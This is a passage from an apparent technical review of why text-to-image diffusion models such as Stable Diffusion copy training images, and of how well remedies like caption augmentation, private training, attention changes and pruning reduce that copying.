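Here $x^*$ is the training image and $\hat{x}$ is the clean image the model predicts from a noisy version of it. In the standard noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the fraction is about 25,000 at the noisiest step, so even a tiny error in the predicted noise ruins the predicted image. The model can therefore produce a recognisable copy at this step only if its loss on that image and caption is extremely low.

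Guidance then pushes generation towards the memorised picture, but the final image also depends on the prediction without a caption:

$$x_0 - x^* = (\hat{x}_c - x^*) + (s-1)(\hat{x}_c - \hat{x}_\varnothing)$$

where $\hat{x}_c$ and $\hat{x}_\varnothing$ are the last predictions with and without the caption. At the usual guidance scale of $s = 7.5$, any remaining difference between them is multiplied by 6.5. A close copy therefore normally requires both predictions to arrive at the memorised picture.

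The prediction without a caption can reach the memorised picture because it starts from a partly denoised image that guidance has already shaped. In the perfect model, a picture with $k$ copies among $N$ dataset entries starts with odds of about $k$ in $N$. The partly denoised image has to supply evidence of about $\ln(N/k)$ before that picture becomes as likely as all the others together. For two billion entries, the evidence needed is 21.4 for an image with one copy and 16.8 for an image with 100. On this logarithmic scale, having 100 copies reduces the evidence needed by only about a fifth, so a strong enough caption could make up for having no duplicates.

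The researchers tested their account on 446 of Webster's prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating 20 images for each. For 135 prompts, at least one output had an SSCD similarity score above 0.7 with the intended training image. The model's predictions for these prompts were closer to the training image than those for the other prompts, from the first prediction to the last.

They also compared a guided step with an unguided one from the same partly denoised image. The guided step changed the prediction the model made next without a caption, and the change tended to be larger in runs that ended in a closer copy. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed similar patterns. These tests support the account of what happens during generation. But the researchers didn't compare images by how many duplicates they had, so the tests can't show whether duplicates or specific captions had made the loss so low.

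A model may be able to reproduce some images without their captions. López Amado and colleagues hid a quarter of each memorised picture and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 fill in the missing part without a caption. The model restored some pictures accurately, particularly those that the researchers' repeated-denoising test had marked as memorised independently of the caption.

### Copying as a loss of variety

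These accounts mostly deal with copies of a whole image. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) also covers template copies. It starts from the common assumption that realistic images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Some changes to a realistic image, such as changing the colour of a sofa or turning a head, leave it realistic. The number of independent changes of this kind is the image's local intrinsic dimension, or LID.

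If a model's LID at an image is zero, the model can't vary the image and reproduces it exactly. If the LID is low but above zero, the model can vary a few things, such as the pattern of a rug, while the room stays the same. This is why a template copy can be far from every training image by a pixel test and still show memorisation. *Losing dimensions* (2024) describes a gradual change in which a model first loses the ability to vary an image's most prominent features, then the finer details, until it produces a near-exact copy.

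Ross and colleagues distinguish two causes by comparing the model's LID with the true LID of the data:

| Cause | Comparison | Example | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The model's LID is lower than the true LID | The model copies one photograph when many similar ones would be realistic | More data, or a model that generalises better |
| The data | The true LID is itself low | The dataset contains many copies of one picture | Changing the data, for example by removing duplicates |

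Exact duplicates provably have a true local intrinsic dimension (LID) of zero, so even a model that learned the data correctly would reproduce them. Adding a caption provably can't raise the true LID, because a caption only adds constraints. Very few pictures fit the title of Hokusai's *Great Wave*, and removing repeats of the print wouldn't change that, so even a model that understood the title perfectly would produce something close to the original.

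In tests of a diffusion model and another type of image generator on CIFAR-10, the training images behind exact copies had unusually low estimated local intrinsic dimensions (LIDs), which suggests that the data caused the copying. For partial copies from the diffusion model, the training images had ordinary LIDs but the outputs had low ones, which suggests overfitting. If this holds more widely, deduplication should work better against exact copies than against partial ones, as the searches of Stable Diffusion 2 also suggest.

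The evidence from Stable Diffusion is less specific. In version 1.5, 86 memorised images tended to have lower LIDs than 4,251 other images. But no method could estimate the true LID at that scale, so the team couldn't tell which cause applied. Simple pictures also have low LIDs, whether or not the model has memorised them. The framework is useful for describing copying and choosing a remedy, but it doesn't predict which unrepeated images a model will overfit.

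### Which unrepeated images are most at risk

Studies seem to disagree about whether a model memorises rare or typical images first. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that isolated images are at greater risk because a model has no close neighbours to blend them with. For example, Ross and colleagues trained a model on 100 points, most of them around a circle, and one point happened to lie in a gap. The model produced near-copies of that point instead of filling the gap.

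In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that models memorize typical examples before unusual ones. They trained models on 20,000 different strings of symbols built from common and rare parts, and the models reproduced the strings made of common parts first. A model trained on 10,000 celebrity faces also copied faces with common combinations of features, such as hair and make-up, earlier than unusual ones.

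Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a model gets more training on a part shared by many examples, even if no whole example is repeated. This resembles template copying, where a model learns a room that appears in many different product photos. They conclude that removing duplicate examples gives no meaningful guarantee of privacy. That conclusion is reasonable, but they didn't measure how much deduplication lowers the risk.

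The two views may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when an example first appeared in a model's outputs. But a model can memorise an unusual image without producing it, as happened with the coloured digits that López Amado and colleagues added to CIFAR-10.

Rare images may therefore be memorised early and reproduced only in response to a specific caption, which would fit the extraction of unrepeated, unusual images from Imagen. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments on rare images used captions.

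### Larger models and web-scale datasets

In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling a network's width halved the time before copying began. That fits the finding that Imagen copied a larger number of unusual images than the smaller Stable Diffusion. However, doubling the width also halved the time the network took to learn to make good pictures. A wider network would therefore copy more than a narrower one if both were trained for the same number of steps, but not if training stopped as soon as each made good pictures. Bonnaire and colleagues tested only networks with 1 million to 16 million weights, while Stable Diffusion has 890 million.

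Marion and Wu's view that training usually ends before copying starts is convincing for a typical image, but it doesn't explain the copies researchers have found. At 300 steps per image, a dataset of 160 million images would need 48 billion steps, about 40,000 times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained for. If memorisation came sooner in proportion to the number of copies, the model would memorise an image only if the dataset held about 40,000 copies of it. Many of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had far fewer copies, and some extracted from Imagen had only one.

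The figure of 300 steps therefore can't apply to these models. Bonnaire and colleagues used a basic training method called stochastic gradient descent, while developers usually use a faster one called Adam. In a test on artificial data, training with Adam went through the same two stages in far fewer steps. Stable Diffusion's much larger network should also memorise sooner.

Captions may matter even more, but Bonnaire and colleagues' models had none. Without captions, every image in the dataset can influence the model's prediction. In the perfect model, when somebody types a caption that belongs to only one image, only that image influences the prediction, however large the dataset is. Real networks apply what they learn from one caption to similar ones, so the effect must be weaker in practice. But it could explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images copied training images when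 each had a unique label, but not when they had no labels.

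## Measures added to deduplication and how well they work

A caption can make a model copy a training image that has no duplicates, so researchers have looked for ways to prevent the copying that remains after deduplication. Some measures change how the model is trained, some change how it generates images, and others edit the trained model. The evidence is strongest for measures that act during generation. They stop most known exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1 and greatly weaken known template copies in version 2, but the resulting images tend to match their prompts less well.

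### Several captions for each image

If a specific caption acts as a key to one picture, giving the picture many captions should make each key weaker. Somepalli and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images. BLIP wrote 20 captions for each image, and every time the model trained on an image, the program picked one of these or the original at random. They also tried cheaper ways of disturbing the captions:

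| Change during training | Dataset similarity score, no duplicates | Score with images and captions repeated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| 20 extra captions per image | 0.420 | 0.470 |
| Noise in the text vectors | 0.560 | 0.598 |
| Random words in place of some captions | 0.565 | 0.580 |
| A few random words within the caption | 0.638 | 0.669 |

Extra captions lowered the score by about 0.2, while removing the duplicates lowered it by only 0.025. A few random words made no difference, so the captions probably have to differ substantially.

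Somepalli and colleagues suggest using a loose test for duplicates and giving the matching images new captions instead of deleting them, which also lets developers keep more of their data. For example, a shop's 100 rug designs could all stay in the dataset. But the new captions would probably still mention a rug, and ordinary product phrases are enough to trigger template copies.

The benefit may be smaller in web-scale training. These models used each image about 160 times, so each of its 21 captions came up about eight times. A model that trains on an image only once uses only one of its captions. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had tested any training-time remedy by training a large model from scratch.

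*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (March 2026) describes a newer way to vary captions. A program detects objects in each training image and adds them to the caption with a rough position, such as "with a dog in the top left". CLIP then scores how well each version $v$ of the caption fits the image, and the program picks one with probability proportional to $S_v^{\gamma}$, where $S_v$ is the score and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the program favours captions that fit better.

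The model trained with new captions had a reported copying rate of 2.6%, compared with 7.4% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. This is weak evidence that the captions reduce copying, because the researchers compared different models instead of training one model with and without the new captions. They also used their own copy detector, which counts some pictures that share only a style as copies. The method is supposed to preserve how well images match their prompts, but the CLIP score, which measures this, was 23.1, compared with 27.8 for version 2.1.

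### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. The usual method changes each training step. The program computes the gradient $g_i$, the change to the weights that example $i$ calls for, and shortens it if it is longer than a limit $C$. It then adds random noise $z$ to the total:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \sigma C z\right)$$

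Here $m$ is the number of examples in the step and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.

Differentially private training gives a mathematical guarantee, which none of the other measures here offers. Adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any result of training by at most a factor of $e^{b}$, apart from a small allowance for failure. The number $b$ is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The guarantee also covers unusual images that occur only once, which deduplication can't protect.

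Differentially private training protects repeated images much less. With a privacy budget of $b$, a single image can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^b$, but if the image has $k$ copies, this limit grows to $e^{kb}$. With a budget of 1, the limit is about 2.7 for a single copy but about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for 50 copies, which is no protection in practice. Private training therefore works best together with deduplication.

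The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that an attempt at private training on CIFAR-10 failed to converge and didn't produce a usable model.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied private training to fine-tuning in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*. They tested it on LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an existing model a new style or subject. They repeated 50 training images 50 times each and used SSCD scores to measure how closely the outputs matched them. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and art images from LAION, the score was 0.83 without a remedy, 0.71 after deduplication, and 0.69 with private training. With celebrity faces, the scores were 0.93, 0.53 and 0.62, in the same order.

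Private training can produce a working add-on with only a small loss of quality. In this test it reduced copying about as much as deduplication did, although the 50 repeats put it at a disadvantage. The team didn't report testing the two together. The method remains unproven for training a full-size text-to-image model from scratch.

### Detecting and adjusting trigger prompts

*Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed recognising a trigger prompt by how much it changes the first noise prediction. Hong and colleagues later used this measure in their own search. They report that a trigger prompt scores higher than an ordinary one in about 96% of comparisons when the measurement uses one starting noise, and 99% when it uses four.

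The remedy adjusts the prompt's text vectors in small steps until the measure falls. The model then generates the picture from the adjusted vectors, and its weights stay the same.

Hong and colleagues compared this with other remedies on MemBench, their collection of trigger prompts. They generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked how many had an SSCD score above 0.5. They also measured the effect on ordinary image captions:

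| Remedy | Outputs above 0.5 | Prompt fit (CLIP) | Aesthetic score | Prompt fit for ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 0.273 | 5.25 | 0.321 |
| Six random numbers in the prompt | 5.5% | 0.258 | 5.06 | 0.298 |
| More attention to the text's start marker | 5.0% | 0.254 | 5.14 | 0.304 |
| Wen and colleagues, medium setting | 5.9% | 0.269 | 5.14 | 0.321 |
| Wen and colleagues, strong setting | 1.5% | 0.264 | 5.11 | 0.321 |
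| Wen and colleagues, strongest setting | 0.1% | 0.242 | 4.97 | 0.321 |

The medium setting cut copying about as much as the random numbers did, but preserved prompt fit better. The strong setting left 1.5% of outputs above the threshold and lowered both prompt fit and aesthetic score by about 3%. Removing nearly all the remaining copies lowered prompt fit by 11%. No setting affected ordinary captions, probably because their scores were too low for the method to adjust them.

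A better remedy should be possible, because a picture can match the trigger prompts well without resembling the memorised image. When the researchers entered these prompts into an image search, the pictures they found had a prompt fit of 0.310 and an SSCD score of only 0.088. Hong and colleagues conclude that none of the remedies they tested is good enough for practical use, though they consider the one by Wen and colleagues the most suitable.

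MemBench may also favour that method, because Hong and colleagues found the benchmark's prompts by looking for high values of the measure that the method lowers. The method could miss prompts that trigger a copy only occasionally, since these may have lower values.

### Changing the model's attention

Two methods from 2026 change how strongly the image model responds to each part of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues call theirs GUARD. At every step, it looks for positions in the text that receive unusually high attention. For each position $i$, it takes the highest attention $M_i$ that any part of the picture pays to it, and computes

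$$Z_i = \frac{M_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation over all positions. If $Z_i$ is above a chosen limit, GUARD weakens the attention to that position. It then combines three noise predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon^{+} - \epsilon_\varnothing) - r\,(\epsilon^{-} - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon^{+}$ is the prediction with weakened attention, and $\epsilon^{-}$ is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. The first difference moves the picture towards the safer version, with strength $s$, and the second moves it away from what the model would normally produce, with strength $r$.

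GUARD was tested mainly on prompts from Webster's list that produced SSCD scores above 0.7. Stable Diffusion 3.0 produced few close matches, so the threshold for that model was lowered to 0.3.

| Copies tested | SSCD before | SSCD with GUARD | CLIP before | CLIP with GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, exact copies | 0.875 | 0.079 | 0.346 | 0.266 |
| Version 1.4, template copies | 0.776 | 0.517 | 0.219 | 0.186 |
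| Version 2.0, template copies | 0.735 | 0.193 | 0.215 | 0.183 |
| Version 3.0, mostly weak matches | 0.337 | 0.168 | 0.213 | 0.181 |

The version 2.0 result matters most for a model trained on deduplicated data, because template copies are the main kind that remains after deduplication. But the table shows results for the settings that reduced copying most while keeping the CLIP score above a minimum, which for template copies allowed a loss of up to 15%. With the settings that gave the best prompt fit, the version 2.0 outputs matched their prompts better than before, with a CLIP score of 0.235, but their average SSCD score was 0.558, still above the usual threshold for a likely copy.

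GUARD performs only modestly better than the older method of Wen and colleagues in most of these tests. The older method lowered the score to 0.260 on version 2.0, with the same prompt fit as GUARD, and to 0.115 on exact copies from version 1.4. The difference was larger on version 3.0, where the older method lowered the score only to 0.303.

Zhao and colleagues tuned GUARD separately for each model and type of copy, using known trigger prompts. A developer who doesn't know which type of copy a prompt will trigger would have to choose one compromise setting, which could give worse results. GUARD also made generation with version 1.4 about 45% slower. Weakening the attention without the push away from the ordinary prediction slowed generation by only about 3% and had no significant effect on the results for 200 ordinary prompts.

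Joo and colleagues, in October 2026, strengthened the words of the prompt instead. Their method spreads the attention over neighbouring positions before it doubles the weight of the words and reduces that of the padding:

$$\hat A = B(A)\,\Lambda$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights, $B$ spreads them, and $\Lambda$ holds the multipliers. The spreading lasts only for the first 5 of 50 steps in version 1.4 and the first 10 in version 2.0, but the new weights stay in place throughout. The method needs no extra runs of the denoising network.

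On Webster's 500 prompts for version 1.4, this method lowered the average SSCD score from 0.544 to 0.227 and the CLIP score from 0.301 to 0.273. On both versions, no competing method in the comparison had both a lower SSCD score and a better prompt fit. The comparison didn't include GUARD, which lowered the average SSCD score on the same prompts and version from 0.524 to 0.201. GUARD reduced the CLIP score by 14% and the newer method reduced it by 9%, but the two teams' scores without a remedy also differ, so we can't rank the methods from these figures.

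Strengthening the words seems to help the model find another way to illustrate the prompt. When one prompt asked for a blue guitar, the model drew a brown guitar and a blue pillow with the attention spread out but the words at normal weight. Doubling the weight made the guitar blue. Across the benchmark, doubling the weight improved prompt fit while the SSCD score stayed about the same.

The team also tested whether the method works simply by weakening the prompt's influence. One variant of the method lowered the SSCD score from 0.547 to 0.346. Keeping the variant's new guidance direction but restoring the original strength gave a score of 0.343, while changing only the strength gave 0.499. Most of the effect therefore comes from the change in direction.

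On DeepFloyd IF, template copies fell from 39% to 20% of outputs, but the CLIP score also fell, from 0.305 to 0.284. ImageReward, a score that predicts which pictures people prefer, fell from 0.40 to 0.11.

A developer could protect ordinary prompts by applying the method only to prompts that the detector of Wen and colleagues flags. Joo and colleagues set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. Average picture quality for ordinary prompts then hardly changed, but the average SSCD score for memorised prompts fell only to 0.348, compared with 0.208 when they treated every prompt. Using the detector therefore made the reduction about 40% smaller.

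### Pruning and filtering the finished model

Pruning switches off selected weights in a trained network. One method, NeMo, looks for neurons that react unusually strongly to prompts known to trigger copying, then tests how much each contributes to the copy. Another, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it receives, and removes weights that score much higher for a trigger prompt than for an empty one.

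NeMo and Wanda both work well on the prompts they target. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested them on images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised and could copy exactly. The share of these images that the model copied in at least one of ten attempts fell from 98% to 20% with NeMo and to zero with Wanda. However, they could still recover images from the model after this kind of pruning. They propose fine-tuning the whole model to remove the images instead, but this also requires developers to know which images the model has memorised.

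Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconsciously Forget*, pruned FLUX without such a list. They chose 256 ordinary captions and trained a mask $m$ that switches parts of the model on or off, making this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert F(z,c) - F_m(z,c)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\frac{\lVert m\rVert_1}{|m|}$$

The first term measures how much the pruned model's output $F_m$ differs from the original output $F$ for noise $z$ and caption $c$, averaged over $N$ values. The second penalises the parts that stay on. The method therefore removes parts of the model that have little effect on its output for ordinary captions, in the hope of removing memorised material with them.

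Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether pictures made from celebrity prompts showed the celebrity. The share that did was 43% or 51% for the original models, depending on the FLUX version, and 17% after medium pruning, with little loss of quality on ordinary captions. Strong pruning reduced the share to 5%, but the CLIP score fell from 0.29 to 0.25. The test doesn't show how much copying the pruning prevented, because a picture can be recognisable without copying any particular photograph, as with the portrait of Barack Obama.

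Yu and colleagues developed a filter for LoRA add-ons that works without the training images or a list. It splits the add-on's changes to the model into separate directions and measures how well each lines up with the main directions of the original model's weights. It removes those that line up no better than a random direction would, on the theory that they hold details of particular images.

For the art images, the filter lowered the SSCD score from 0.83 to 0.49, and prompt fit improved. The filter reduced copying more than deduplication did on all three datasets with Stable Diffusion 1.5. But deduplication did better with the larger SDXL model and celebrity faces, scoring 0.56 against the filter's 0.67. The filter compares an add-on with the model it modifies, so it can't remove images that the original model had already memorised.

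### Copies that nobody has found

Searches have probably found only some of the images that these models can reproduce. A measure that needs a list of them can't protect the others:

| Measure | What the developer needs | Could it cover unknown copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Several captions per image | A new training run | Yes, mainly for images the model sees repeatedly |
| Private training | A new training run | Yes, especially for images without duplicates |
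| Adjusting flagged prompts | Control over generation, and known prompts to set the threshold | Yes, if the prompt gives a strong signal |
| Changing attention | Control over generation, and known prompts to choose the settings | Yes, in principle |
| Comparing outputs with training images | The training images | Yes, if the comparison recognises the copy |
| NeMo or Wanda | Known trigger prompts | No, apart from accidental effects |
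| Pruning with ordinary captions | A few hundred captions | Possibly |
| Filtering an add-on | The add-on and the original model | Yes, for images memorised by the add-on |

The most direct approach is to compare outputs with the training images. Somepalli and colleagues suggest rejecting any output that is too similar to a training image. Another method, Anti-Memorization Guidance, searches for similar training images during generation and steers away from them. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it lowered the score for the art images to 0.46, slightly better than their own filter. But the search requires extra computation, and it can miss copied fragments or shared layouts that the similarity test doesn't detect.

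The methods that adjust prompts or attention don't need a list while running, but researchers have mostly tested them on prompts already known to trigger copies. Webster and the MemBench team found many of those prompts by their unusually strong effect at the first step. An everyday phrase that only sometimes leads to a copied background may have a weaker effect.

These methods also leave the memorised images in the model's weights, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A company that runs the model on its own servers can apply the methods to every request, but users who can download the model, as with Stable Diffusion, can turn them off.
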